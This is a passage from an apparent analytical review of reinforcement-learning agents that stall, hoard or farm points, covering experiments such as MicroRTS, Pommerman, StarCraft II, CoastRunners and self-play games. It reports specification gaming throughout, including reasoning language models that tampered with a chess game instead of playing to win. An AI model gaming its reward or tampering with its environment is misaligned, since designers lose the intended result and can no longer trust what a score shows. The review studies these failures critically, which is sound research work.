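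Hoarding shows more directly in the production task, where shaped agents harvested everything before making soldiers, even though the shaped reward was 7 for each combat unit and only 1 for each building, harvest or delivery. Huang and Ontañón suggest that the agents discovered the easy harvesting rewards first and looked for others only when those ran out. The delay hardly changed the final output, which averaged 9.57 units, compared with 9.48 for fast-handover agents with the skipping rule.

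The fast-handover agents learned to harvest and produce at the same time. Their scores dropped between 1 million and 2 million training steps, as the main agent took over and abandoned the helper's routine, and then recovered. The slow-handover agents with the skipping rule kept the helper's routine of harvesting everything first. In the full game, however, the fast handover gave the main agent too little guidance to win. The slow handover with the skipping rule gave it enough, so guidance that lasts long enough to teach an agent to win can also teach it to hoard.

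The later MicroRTS experiments by Huang and colleagues suggest that a stronger opponent does not remove the conflict between shaped reward and winning. They used a similar shaped reward, but trained most of their agents against the competition winner CoacAI. Runs of the same method earned nearly equal shaped reward but had drastically different win and loss records. Agents that used one way of controlling units built more barracks, produced more soldiers and harvested more than agents that used another. They earned much higher shaped reward as a result, but their game results were about the same.

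The best agent in the later study nevertheless won 91% of its games against 13 different programs. Stronger opponents may partly explain this, but the study also used a larger map, let agents command all their units at once and trained them for 300 million steps. It also gave 10 points for a win instead of 5, and 4 points for a combat unit instead of 7. A fair test of the opponents' effect would keep these conditions the same.

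### Winning by standing still in Pommerman

In Pommerman, up to four players move around an 11-by-11 grid and place bombs to eliminate one another. *Know your Enemy* (Weil, Meuser and colleagues, 2023) studied the version in which every player fights alone and a game lasts at most 800 steps. The agent received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It got no reward for collecting items or surviving, and rewards were not discounted, so a late win counted as much as an early one.

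The agent combined a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores possible sequences of moves before choosing one. The network suggested promising moves and estimated who would win. One type of search, which I'll call the fixed-script search, assumed that all opponents would follow the known script. Another, which I'll call the two-player search, also explored alternative moves by the nearest opponent, using the agent's own network to guess which moves were likely.

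The network first learned to imitate scripted players from a million recorded samples of play. Weil and colleagues then trained it with reinforcement learning in five runs of 50 rounds each. In each round, the agent played 100,000 steps against the scripted opponents, and the network learned to predict both the moves chosen by the search and the results of the games. The improved network then guided the search in the next round.

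With the fixed-script search, the win rate rose from about 80% to 90%. Equally skilled players would each win 25% of games if there were no draws. Over the 50 rounds, these agents idled more and more often, until idling was their most common action. They waited for their opponents and moved mainly to avoid bombs. Weil and colleagues explain that this worked because the scripted players often put themselves in danger.

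In Pommerman, an agent can win by attacking or by surviving while its opponents destroy themselves or each other. Standing still may therefore be close to a best response to these opponents, even when the reward depends only on the result. The attack-or-wait model leaves out this possibility because an agent in that model can win only by attacking.

### Moving the agents to the official game

Weil and colleagues next tested their agents in the official version of Pommerman, against its scripted players. The table compares these results with those against the training script. All the agents in the table used the training script to model their opponents' behaviour. Those trained by reinforcement had completed 15 rounds, about when the win rate peaked for agents that started without imitation.

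| Agent | Wins, training script | Wins, official script | Ties, training script | Ties, official script |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Imitation, fixed-script search | 78% | 78% | 7% | 12% |
| Imitation, two-player search | 91% | 66% | 6% | 32% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 94% | 65% | 2% | 30% |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 82% | 74% | 7% | 22% |

The agent refined by reinforcement learning won 94% of its games against the training script and 65% against the official one. Its loss rate, calculated from the win and tie rates, rose only from 4% to 5%, so nearly all the missing wins had become ties. The agent had won by waiting against the training script, and against the official one it often waited until time ran out. Most ties across the official tests were games that reached the 800-step limit.

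Movement records also show that agents that learned by imitation explored the map, while those trained from scratch by reinforcement learning stayed very close to where they started. Games played by the agents trained from scratch averaged 332 steps against the training script and about 490 in the official version.

The two-player search agent used no reinforcement learning, yet its win rate fell almost as far as the refined agents' did, from 91% to 66%. Weil and colleagues suspect that its search assumed the opponents would play too well, which made it overly defensive. The refined agents' drop in wins is therefore not enough to show that reinforcement learning caused the stalling. The agents trained from scratch were the most immobile, but their win rate fell by only 8 percentage points.

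The most informative comparison is between the two imitation-trained agents that used the fixed-script search, one of which was refined with further reinforcement learning. Against the training script, the refined agent won 94% of games and the other won 78%. Against the official script, the refined agent won only 65%, while the other again won 78%. Both used the same search method, so the extra training probably made the refined agent depend more on the habits of its training opponents. However, the official tests covered only 100 games per model, and the refined agents' win rates varied by about 9 percentage points between models.

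Weil and colleagues predict that passive play will fail against better opponents. The official script is a different opponent but not clearly a better one, so testing against it does not settle the prediction. They also did not train the same agent against a stronger script to see whether it stayed active. The main evidence that weak opponents caused the passivity is that the agents won by standing still while careless opponents made mistakes. In preliminary experiments, agents trained by self-play also became passive, so careless scripts cannot be the only cause.

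### Defensive tennis

Mohan's tennis agent also won by waiting for its opponent to fail, but its reward depended on more than the match result. Mohan represented the opponent's skill as a number that changed the odds of winning or losing each shot. This number rose in stages from 0.40 to 0.50 over 1,500 matches. The finished agent won 98.2% of 500 matches at skill 0.50 and 49 of 50 at skill 0.55.

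The agent answered about 94% of serves with a blocked return, the safest option. According to Mohan, professional players do this roughly 20% to 30% of the time. Defensive lobs made up 60% to 64% of the agent's shots during rallies, compared with 5% to 15% for professionals, and it approached the net at most 1% of the time. These proportions hardly changed when Mohan tested the agent against opponents of different skill, although matches lengthened on average from 464 steps against the weakest opponent to 592 against the strongest.

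Mohan attributes the caution partly to a heavy penalty for losing points. An early version subtracted 5 for each lost point, and its agents used blocked returns 87% of the time. Mohan then reduced the penalty to 1 and added bonuses for winning points with aggressive shots, and reports that play became more balanced. However, the finished agent still blocked about 94% of returns, which contradicts this. Under the final reward, winning a point added at least 1 and losing one subtracted at most 1, so a heavier penalty for losing can't explain the finished agent's caution.

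The 0.05 reward for each continued shot is a more plausible explanation for some of the lobbing. Under Mohan's basic shot odds, a player wins about 55% of rallies by playing only lobs and 56% by playing only neutral shots, yet the agent lobbed about eight times as often as it played neutral shots. A rally of lobs averages about nine shots and yields 0.40 in continuation rewards, while a rally of neutral shots averages about six and yields 0.26. These figures ignore discounting, fatigue and the larger bonuses, so they show only that the reward could favour lobs even if lobs don't win more points.

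Some earlier agents stalled by rallying defensively instead of taking risks, so their matches often reached the 750-step limit. In response, Mohan added a penalty for unfinished matches and rewards for ending points, increased the penalty per step, and changed the rally odds. Mohan made these changes at the same time, so the study can't show which of them helped.

Mohan's comparison with a simpler learning algorithm is also hard to interpret. The agent trained with that algorithm chose lobs for 76% of its shots and won only 1 match in 100. Under the final shot odds, a player this defensive should win more than half its rallies. Mohan calls this agent an early baseline and describes a complete rewrite of the simulator during the project, so the two agents may have played under different rules.

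The opponent could also have contributed, since it never adapted to the agent's safe shots. Mohan did not train an agent with the same reward against an adaptive opponent, or an agent rewarded only for points against the same opponent. Either experiment would help show why the agent played so cautiously.

### Changing both the reward and the opponent

In the MicroRTS comparison, different rewards led to different behaviour against the same random player, which suggests that the reward is a cause. The Pommerman agents became passive without any reward for surviving or collecting, so the opponents may also be a cause. Neither study varied both the reward and the opponents, so they don't show how the two causes interact.

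In *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play*, Kliem and Dasgupta (2023) trained a simulated marine robot to defend its flag in a capture-the-flag game against one of two scripted attackers. The easy attacker followed a fixed path between the bases and ignored the defender. The hard attacker steered away from the defender while trying to reach the flag. The defender received a reward of 100 for tagging the attacker before it took the flag, 50 for tagging it afterwards, and −100 for leaving the field.

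Kliem and Dasgupta added different shaping rewards to these points. One encouraged the defender to approach the attacker, another discouraged it from approaching the edge of the field, and a third rewarded it for saving energy, with a bonus of 0.5 for each step it remained stopped. The table shows how often the defender stood still after training with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

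| Shaped reward | Easy attacker | Hard attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Approach the attacker | Often | Rarely |
| Avoid the edge | Often | More often, with poor scores |
| Save energy | Often | Very often, with scores 50% to 60% lower |

Against the easy attacker, the defender learned to stop on the attacker's path and wait for it. It did this under every shaped reward except one that combined the approach and edge rewards at double strength. Against the hard attacker, the defender kept moving under most rewards, so the opponent affected how passive the defender was even when the reward stayed the same. Rewarding the defender for saving energy made it stand still against the hard attacker too, so the reward also affected passivity.

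A defender that stands still in this game is not always stalling, because waiting on a predictable attacker's path is an efficient way to tag it, and each tag scores points. Even against the hard attacker, the energy-saving defender found a partly useful position beside its flag, where it could tag the attacker on the way out. However, defenders trained against one attacker scored much worse against the other, so a waiting place that worked well against the easy attacker did not work as a general defence.

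How often defenders stood still depended on the learning algorithm as well as on the reward and the opponent. In additional experiments with DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action, defenders rarely stopped when they received only the game's points. They stopped much more often once Kliem and Dasgupta added the energy bonus.

*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) describes a training run that failed because of the combination of a shaped reward and a scripted opponent. At the start of each game, a squad receives one of four tactical instructions, with a shaped reward to match. One instruction is to retreat. One of the scripted opponents also retreats, attacking only when a squad member comes close. After about 1.6 million steps, training collapsed because both sides were backing away and the squad was collecting shaped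 reward without fighting.

The developers kept the reward but stopped giving the retreat instruction against this opponent and a more balanced one. They still gave the instruction against an opponent that charged at the squad. This suggests that a reward for retreating is most dangerous when the opponent doesn't chase. But the evidence is a single failed run, with no controlled comparison of the combinations.

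Pasumarti and colleagues trained racing drones with and without a rival, using two kinds of reward. On the harder track without obstacles, drones trained alone averaged 4.3 metres per second with rewards only for gates and laps, and 5.0 with a continuous reward for progress. A drone trained against a rival with gate and lap rewards beat the drone trained alone with the progress reward in 42 of 50 races on that track. Adding a rival to training with the progress reward did not help, and often led to more defeats.

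Competition therefore helped with one kind of reward but not with the other. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the progress-trained drones also received a reward for overtaking once they had a rival. The rival also learned during training, unlike the scripted opponents in MicroRTS and Pommerman. The drones that trained alone were slower but still completed the course, so their results concern caution more than stalling.

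### Opponent strength and playing strength

Other recent experiments vary the training opponent more carefully but measure only how well the agent plays. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) compared four ways of choosing opponents while keeping the other settings fixed. Agents improved well when they chose their own opponents or faced progressively stronger ones. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that training against the current version of the learner worked better in this card game than training against one fixed script. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) used opponents ranging from random players to tree searches with up to 1,000 simulations.

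These experiments record ratings or win rates, which don't show whether an agent stalled. A weak agent may be active but clumsy, and the Pommerman agents won more than 90% of their games by doing very little. Recording how often each agent idled or reached the time limit would have helped show whether it stalled.

A strategy learned against simple opponents can also work against more complex ones. *IRumAI* (2026) describes a program for the card game Indian rummy that trained by reinforcement learning against two simple scripts. Its policy transferred to more complex, search-based opponents that it had not faced during this training. But the program had first learned to imitate one of those stronger opponents from 10,000 games, and a penalty kept it close to that starting policy early in reinforcement learning. Its skill against the stronger opponents may therefore have come from the imitation,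 and training against the simple scripts may have done little to weaken it.

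## Reports of single systems that avoided losing or farmed points

Controlled comparisons like those in MicroRTS and Pommerman are rare. Many of the best-known examples of stalling and hoarding come from teams that noticed the behavior while training an agent for another purpose. One of the more detailed reports concerns the first agents that DeepMind trained on StarCraft II.

### StarCraft II agents that never won

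In 2017, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents to play StarCraft against the easiest of its ten built-in players. Both sides played Terran, one of the game's three races, on a map that professionals use. The agents acted about three times a second, so they made roughly 5,000 decisions in a game that reached the 30-minute limit and ended in a tie.

The team trained each of three neural network designs on outcome reward and, separately, on the game's running score. They did 100 training runs for each method, with randomly chosen settings. Each run lasted 600 million decisions, enough for about 120,000 full-length games, but no agent learned to win.

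The most successful agent trained on outcome reward avoided constant losses by lifting its Terran buildings into the air and moving them out of range. A player loses only when the enemy has destroyed all of that player's buildings, and the built-in player then had trouble finishing the game within 30 minutes. This turned losses worth −1 into ties worth 0.

In the attack-or-wait model, this agent had almost no chance of winning by attacking (p near zero), and flying away reduced the risk of waiting (h). The built-in player was both overpowered and weak for this learner. The reward ranked the results correctly, so the best explanation is that the agent had not learned to win and the time limit gave it something to gain by surviving. If ties had counted as losses, the agent would have gained nothing by flying away, but an agent that never won would have scored −1 in every game and had no better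 result to learn from.

Vinyals and colleagues also trained the same designs on short practice tasks, and the results help explain why the agents couldn't win. The agents could fight with an army they were given, but they could hardly build one. One task rewards the agent for producing marines, the basic Terran soldiers, and offers only the actions needed to do so. The best of the three designs averaged a score of 6, while a novice human averaged 138. In another task, the agent starts with nine marines and fights a group of enemies. All three designs averaged about 100 points, and the novice averaged 41.

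Most of the agents trained on the running score instead kept their starting workers mining and built nothing. Mining raises that score. Spending the minerals on soldiers leaves it unchanged, and losing the soldiers lowers it. Destroying an enemy building adds nothing, because the score counts only the player's own possessions. Winning also adds nothing, and it ends the mining income.

The mining agents in the full game had the wrong reward, which explains why they didn't attack, but they also failed to learn how to earn much of it. They stopped at their starting workers, even though buying a new worker leaves the score unchanged and then raises income for the rest of the game. In the practice task for gathering resources, an agent acting at random averaged 12 points, presumably because it kept calling its workers away from the minerals. The three trained designs averaged between about 3,350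 and 3,980, and the novice human averaged 6,880. Only the best of the three designs learned to make more workers. The other two never got past the easy first improvement of leaving their workers alone.

StarCraft agents have improved greatly since 2017. By 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar had reached grandmaster level after learning from human games and then training in a league. Dharna and colleagues count it among the systems that challenged top human players. The 2017 results come from simple agents trained from scratch, so they provide little evidence of what stronger methods would do in the same game.

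### A card player that stopped playing

A much smaller experiment gives clearer evidence that an agent can become passive because it gives up too soon. Hurwitz and Marwala (2007), in *Multi-Agent Modeling Using Intelligent Agents in the Game of Lerpa*, trained an agent to play Lerpa, a card game for four players. Each player receives three cards and decides whether to play the hand or fold. Those who stay in play three rounds, called tricks, each won by the highest card. In the simulation, a player gained one chip for each trick won, lost three chips for staying in and winning none, and neither gained nor lost chips by folding.

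Hurwitz and Marwala report what they call cowardice in a card-playing agent whose three opponents never folded and chose their cards at random. The agent soon began to fold every hand because it was losing chips. After about 40 hands it tried a few more, lost, and then stopped playing for good.

For a beginner, folding every hand was better than playing every hand, because folding loses no chips. When all four players stay in, they share three tricks, so at least one player wins none and loses three chips, and the four together can never come out ahead. If luck alone decided each trick, a player would win no tricks in about 42% of hands and lose about half a chip per hand on average. A skilled player can do better by folding bad hands and playing good ones, but an agent that always folds never learns which hands are good.

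Hurwitz and Marwala considered making the agent try more random actions, but this made it too much like its opponents. Instead they forced it to play the first 200 hands and then let it decide for itself. After that, it did consistently better than the random players. Only the agent's early experience changed, not the reward or the opponents, so the experiment supports the third cause, that the agent had not yet learned to win. The main weakness is that the comparison rests on a single agent.

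In later tests, Hurwitz and Marwala varied the penalty by changing how heavily an agent weighed the risk of winning no tricks. Raising the weight from 3 to 4 produced a conservative player that stayed in only with the best hands, and lowering it to 2 produced an aggressive one. Folding was sometimes correct. When the researchers dealt the same cards repeatedly, a player with a losing hand learned to fold after about 25 games.

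Agents that trained against one another earned more chips than the agent that faced random players. Hurwitz and Marwala conclude that agents learn far better against intelligent opponents. That may be true, but chips are not a fair measure of learning, because intelligent opponents fold. Folding leaves the three tricks to fewer players, and a player who stays in alone wins all of them. The agents could therefore have earned more chips without playing their cards any better.

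### Opponents that could not catch up or shoot back

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, agents kept away from opponents that could not stop them. Two teams played in a simulated yard with movable boxes and ramps. According to OpenAI, the hiders received +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The seekers had to stand still at the start of each game so that the hiders could run away or rearrange the yard.

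In early versions of the hide-and-seek game, the yard had no boundary. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run backwards indefinitely, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then enclosed the yard and added a penalty for going too far outside it.

Running away worked well under the rules, since the hiders' task was to stay out of sight. It was a problem only because the researchers wanted to see more inventive play. The seekers could not counter it because the hiders had a head start and unlimited space. The case therefore fits the second cause, but the seekers failed more because of the map than because they lacked skill, since a cleverer seeker would not have helped unless it could also catch up.

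The results from the final version, which used an enclosed yard, support this reading. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2020), the paper on the experiment, describes six stages of play. In the first, the seekers learn to chase and the hiders learn to run away crudely. In the second, the hiders build forts out of boxes instead of relying on running away.

It is unclear how often the hiders ran endlessly. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders "would always win" this way. Packt Hub, a technology news site, summarized OpenAI's own list of surprises and wrote that hiders ran endlessly with a box "in rare cases" when there was no penalty for leaving. Both statements could be true if the hiders learned the trick in few training runs but always won once they had learned it, or if the two accounts describe different versions of the yard. It is also unclear whether the walls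 or the penalty solved the problem, because the final version had both.

A flaw in the simulator can also make opponents harmless. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that imitated the shooting game Doom. In some games, the agent moved in ways that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all. It could also make fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game, so an agent that relied on them would fail there.

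Observers can also misread why agents run away. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each soldier. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that results kept improving in the first experiments without shaped reward, but the agents had learned to run out of the area that the training software controlled. The game's own scripted player then took over their soldiers and fought the battle for them. Someone who watched only the soldiers' movements might have thought the agents were avoiding the fight. The developers changed the boundary so that the scripted player no longer stepped in.

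### Points that keep coming back

The CoastRunners boat is probably the most familiar example of an agent that collects points instead of winning. Players of this racing game score by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers used this score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect progress in the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing its turns to hit each target as it returned. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored about 20% more than human players on average.

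The reward clearly caused this behavior. OpenAI reports that the boat scored more by circling than it could have by completing the course normally, as the designers intended. The StarCraft miners, by contrast, earned much less reward than they could have. The rival boats hardly mattered, since beating them earned no points in itself and colliding with them did not stop the agent from scoring.

OpenAI suggested that the agent could learn from recordings of human players, who nearly all try to finish, or from occasional human judgements of its play. It could also train on many similar games and learn that the goal of a race is to finish. OpenAI presented these as research directions and did not report trying them on the boat. Dharna and colleagues add that the agent would probably not have learned to circle on a course with no lagoon or with differently placed targets. That is plausible, but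 nobody reports having tested it.

A similar problem arose in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, where agents fight enemy soldiers. The designers gave the agents a shaped reward for reducing an enemy's health or shields. Soldiers of the Protoss race slowly regrow their shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on the project, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to spare Protoss soldiers they could have killed, wait for their shields to recover and then damage them again.

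Suppose an enemy has 50 points of health and 50 of shield. An agent that kills it at once earns reward for 100 points of damage, while one that first lets the shield recover three times earns reward for 250. Delay increases the reward, but only if the enemy does little harm while it recovers. This case combines the first two causes, a reward for the wrong thing and an opponent that does not punish the agent for exploiting it. The developers later patched the reward.

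Peter Whidden rewarded his Pokémon agent whenever the screen looked new, to encourage it to explore. The agent had no opponent to beat at the time. It left its starting room and then stayed near some animated water and flowers, because the animation kept producing screens that counted as new. Whidden raised the amount by which a screen had to differ to count as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. He describes no other change, so the reward is a more convincing cause of the behavior than it would be if the map had changed too.

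### A paused game and an unbeatable chess engine

A program that paused Tetris to avoid losing often appears in lists of reinforcement learning failures, but reinforcement learning did not produce it. Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, describes how the program plays old Nintendo games:

1. A person plays the game for a short time while the program records the console's memory, which holds only 2,048 bytes.
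2. The program looks for values in memory that tend to rise as the person plays, such as the score or the level number. It treats increases in these values as progress.
3. It then tries out different button presses in a simulated console and chooses those that lead to the most progress.

Some measures of progress combine several values in order of importance. For example, the program may compare the world number first, and the level number only if the worlds are equal. Moving from the last level of one world to the first level of the next therefore counts as progress, even though the level number falls.

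Murphy's program paused Tetris just before it would have lost and left it paused. Murphy had not trained it to do this over many games. It searched for good button presses as it played. It had no opponent, so the case offers no evidence about training against weak or strong players, but it does show that a program can stall without training. If every other option makes the measured position worse and pausing leaves it unchanged, any program that picks the option with the highest value will pause. In the attack-or-wait model, the pause button reduces the risk of waiting to zero.

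In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) instructed language models to win against a chess engine that was far too strong for them. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, often tampered with the game instead of trying to win by playing chess. Other models generally did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

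The StarCraft agent that could not win settled for a tie, while many of the chess models looked for another way to win, possibly because they were told to win and a draw would not have been enough. The chess models could also act outside the rules of the game, whereas the StarCraft agent could only give orders to its units and buildings. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell which of these mattered. The chess models had also been trained beforehand, so their behaviour shows how they responded to an overpowered opponent, but not what they would have learned by training against one.

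### How the stories were collected

Several of these cases appear in the collection by Dharna and colleagues, which contains 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their makers. Sixteen are new, most of them directly from the scientists involved, and the other ten come from published papers, interviews and blog posts. The accounts draw on the work of more than 100 researchers.

First-hand accounts are useful because they often describe the reward, the behaviour and the fix, details that second-hand versions tend to leave out. One reliable case is also enough to show that a behaviour is possible. For example, the StarCraft agent that lifted its buildings shows that outcome reward alone does not always prevent stalling.

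The collection cannot show how often such things happen. Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". They posted the request on social media and in their professional networks, and also wrote to researchers who had told them such stories before. A team whose agent simply learned to play the game had nothing to send. The same 26 stories could have come from 260 projects if one in ten produced a good story, or from 26,000 if only one in a thousand did.

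Dharna and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a tendency towards unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. Their examples come from many fields, including games, robotics and language models, so the problem is not confined to one kind of system. But the examples do not show how often it occurs in any field.

Collections of such reports may overrepresent strange ways of collecting points and underrepresent ordinary stalling. A boat that circles in flames makes a memorable story. An agent that stands in a corner until time runs out may look like another failed training run, and its developers may change a setting and forget about it.

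The StarCraft baselines are better evidence of how common stalling is, because Vinyals and colleagues set out to measure how well simple agents played and reported the failures too. They state that no agent won and that most of those trained on the running score only kept mining. But they describe the flying buildings only for the most successful agent, so even this report does not show how many agents learned to stall.

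The chess experiment counted how often each model tampered with the game, but it used a task that the models could hardly complete honestly, so the counts may not apply to ordinary use. Dharna and colleagues mostly leave out staged tests and prefer behaviour that arose during unrelated research. Their cases are therefore more natural, but they come without counts.

Collected stories are also weak evidence about causes. Dharna and colleagues separate faults in the reward from faults in the environment, but they sometimes decide between the two by how the researchers fixed the problem. They file the hide-and-seek case under the environment, but explain that it could easily have gone under the reward because the researchers changed both. They also say they would have classed the agents that left the StarCraft battlefield as a reward problem if the developers had penalized leaving instead of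 changing the boundary. The agents' behaviour would have been identical. A successful fix shows one way to stop a behaviour, but another might have worked just as well.

Details can also change as a story is retold, even by careful writers. Dharna and colleagues set out to check the accuracy of their accounts, yet they call CoastRunners an Atari game. OpenAI's original post shows a game in a web page, which the agent played through OpenAI's Universe software. In their article for DeepMind, Krakovna and colleagues describe the boat's points as a shaped reward that changed the best policy. In OpenAI's account, the points were the game's own score, which the researchers had expected to be a good enough measure of racing. The lesson therefore depends on whether the designers added a reward that looked helpful but backfired or adopted an existing score without checking what it rewarded.

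## Self-play experiments in games and with language models

Most of the opponents described so far followed fixed rules. A passive agent could keep winning, drawing or collecting reward because these opponents did not adapt. In self-play, the opponent learns too, so it can come to exploit any weakness in the agent's play.

### Why a learning opponent should punish waiting

Suppose two copies of an agent play a game that pays 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and both only wait. Each copy then faces a harmless opponent, and every game ends in a draw at the time limit. Eventually one copy attacks by chance. If an attack on a waiting player succeeds with probability p, the attacker averages p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. At p = 0.7 that is 0.4, which beats the 0 from a draw, so training makes attacks more common. A waiting player averages −0.4 against an attack, so waiting gets worse as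 attacks spread. In the attack-or-wait model, self-play raises h, the chance that the opponent ends the game.

The argument depends on p being above one half. In a game that favours the defender, attacking a waiting player loses on average, so two perfect players would both wait, and the resulting draws would be correct play.

For self-play to discourage stalling, the copies also have to find a successful attack. DeepMind's first StarCraft II agents never learned to beat even the easiest built-in player. A second agent equally bad at building an army would have been easier to beat, but it would have posed little threat to a player who waited.

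### When waiting pays both sides

Waiting can be stable even when attacks usually succeed, if the two players' rewards do not sum to zero. In the earlier hoarding example, a win is worth 10, a loss −10 and waiting undisturbed 20. A player who attacks a waiting opponent wins 80% of the time. If both attack, each wins half the time. The table gives the agent's average reward first and the opponent's second.

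| | Opponent attacks | Opponent waits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent attacks | 0, 0 | 6, −6 |
| Agent waits | −6, 6 | 20, 20 |

When both players wait, switching to attacking lowers a player's payoff from 20 to 6, and when both attack, switching to waiting lowers it from 0 to −6. Both waiting and both attacking are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, and learning can end at either one. With these numbers, attacking is better only if the opponent attacks more than 70% of the time, so two beginners who each attack half the time would drift towards waiting.

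The problem arises when both players wait, because each then collects 20 without taking anything from the other. OpenAI avoided this in Dota 2 by subtracting the enemy team's reward from each team's own. The same subtraction would change the 20, 20 in the table to 0, 0, and attacking would then be better whatever the opponent did.

Training against an opponent that is also learning can make an agent cautious. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, trained two agents to cross a 64-by-64 grid without colliding. Each agent received a reward for reaching the far side, a small penalty for every step and a large penalty for a collision. Although the starting positions were symmetric, one agent learned to go straight ahead while the other learned to step aside or wait for it to pass. The roles depended on which agent found the reward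 first.

Reddi and Vinnicombe compare this with Hawks and Doves, a model of animal conflict in which the best strategy is aggression against a timid rival and caution against an aggressive one. The agent that gave way still reached its goal, so it was waiting as a sensible response to its opponent rather than stalling.

### Penalties and passive play in MiniHedgemony

Wang and Soatto, in *MiniHedgemony*, changed the reward while both sides learned. The work was a student project for the Stanford course CS224R, with a final report dated 2025. The game is a reduced version of Hedgemony, a wargame that the research organisation RAND designed for defence planners. An attacker and a defender allocate limited resources over 20 turns. They move simultaneously, and neither sees the full state of the game.

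Each side first trained for 150 million steps against a rule-based opponent, because two agents that both start by playing randomly can reinforce each other's bad habits. In the self-play that followed, one side learned at a time. It played against frozen versions of the other side drawn from a pool, and the program regularly saved a copy of the learner to its own side's pool.

With rewards that followed the game's own rules, later versions consistently beat earlier ones over about 50 generations. Wang and Soatto measured strength in Elo, a chess rating scale on which a player with a 100-point lead is expected to score about 64%. The attacking side rose from below 300 to nearly 1,600, and the defending side from about 1,000 to nearly 2,000. Later in training, the attacking side gained about 140 points per 100 million steps and the defending side about 77. They suggest that defence is harder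 to learn because a defender has to prepare for several possible attacks.

Two later additions to the reward each led to passive play and many games that ran out of time. One penalised bad outcomes more heavily, to imitate loss aversion, and the other penalised actions. In some of the failed runs, the two sides learned to preserve their scores together instead of competing.

Wang and Soatto think the added penalties counted caution twice, since the game already rewards hedging against an uncertain future. A more general explanation may be that the penalties can make attacking worse than a draw. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, an attack that succeeds 60% of the time averages 0.2, which is better than a draw. If a loss is worth −2, the same attack averages −0.2. With the original payoffs and a penalty of 0.03 per action, an attack that takes ten actions averages −0.1. Either change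 makes the two sides' combined payoff from fighting negative, so an opponent that learns has less reason to punish waiting. These numbers are illustrative, because Wang and Soatto do not state the size of their penalties.

Neither addition was potential-based, but even potential-based shaping can affect play when several agents learn. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko, whom Wang and Soatto cite, showed that such shaping can preserve a game's equilibria and still change which one the learners reach. In the payoff table above, that could determine whether two agents end up fighting or waiting.

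The project has serious limits as evidence. Its agents are below human level, and the report gives no results for separate random seeds. The main result covers about 50 generations, but learning speed is calculated from generation 140 onward, and the report does not explain the difference. The agents with penalties never reached the point where later versions reliably beat earlier ones, so the report compares successful training with failed training. Training was also fragile without the penalties, and unstable learning may have caused some of the passivity. Both sides learned in every league run, so the project cannot show how the same penalties would have worked against a fixed opponent.

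### Four players who do better by drawing

Weil and colleagues cite the passive play in their preliminary Pommerman self-play as a further reason to add rewards during the game. They give no numbers or details, so the remark alone is weak evidence, but their scoring system suggests a reason to believe it.

When one of the four players wins, that player gets 1 and the other three get −1 each, so the average reward is (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5. When all four survive to the time limit, each gets 0. The players therefore do better on average by leaving one another alone, even though the reward depends only on the result.

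The same scores have no such effect with two players, because their average is 0 whether the game ends in a win or a draw. Giving the winner of a four-player game 3 points instead of 1 would make that average 0 too. Weil and colleagues did not try this, and a player might still wait for the other three to weaken one another.

### Strategies that beat one another

Self-play can also cycle through strategies. In a hypothetical strategy game, rushing beats hoarding because the hoarder has no army, defending beats rushing, and hoarding beats defending because the defender spends early on protection it doesn't need. An agent that trains only against its latest version may move from hoarding to rushing to defending and back to hoarding. Each new strategy beats the one before it, but the agent gains no lasting strength. Whether the final agent hoards depends on when training stops.

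A pool of past opponents works against this, because a hoarder still meets rushers from earlier in training. Wang and Soatto kept pools for this reason, though theirs were much smaller than the leagues of large projects. In an older method, fictitious play, each player responds to the average of its opponent's past strategies. In two-player zero-sum games, this average converges to an equilibrium. In the example, the equilibrium is an equal mix of the three strategies if each wins by the same margin.

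Evidence of cycling is limited. In one version of the MiniHedgemony training, agents improved, collapsed and then partly recovered. A penalty for moving too far from a saved version of the policy made training more stable. Either a cycle or a few overly large updates could produce this pattern. Matches between saved versions can distinguish the two causes, because in a cycle version A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Wang and Soatto ran such matches for the agents rewarded by the game's own rules and found nearly steady improvement.

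### An agent that won without shaped reward

The strongest agent for Generals.io, an online strategy game with several thousand active players, was trained in a way that seemed to encourage stalling. In the two-player game, each player has a base, called a general, on a mostly hidden grid of up to 23 by 23 cells, and wins by capturing the enemy general. Each general and captured castle produces one soldier every other turn, and each ordinary cell that a player owns produces one every 50 turns.

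In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) gave their agent a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no reward during play. They did not discount rewards, and they ended games at 2,048 turns with 0 for both sides. A losing agent could therefore have received 0 instead of −1 by surviving until the cutoff.

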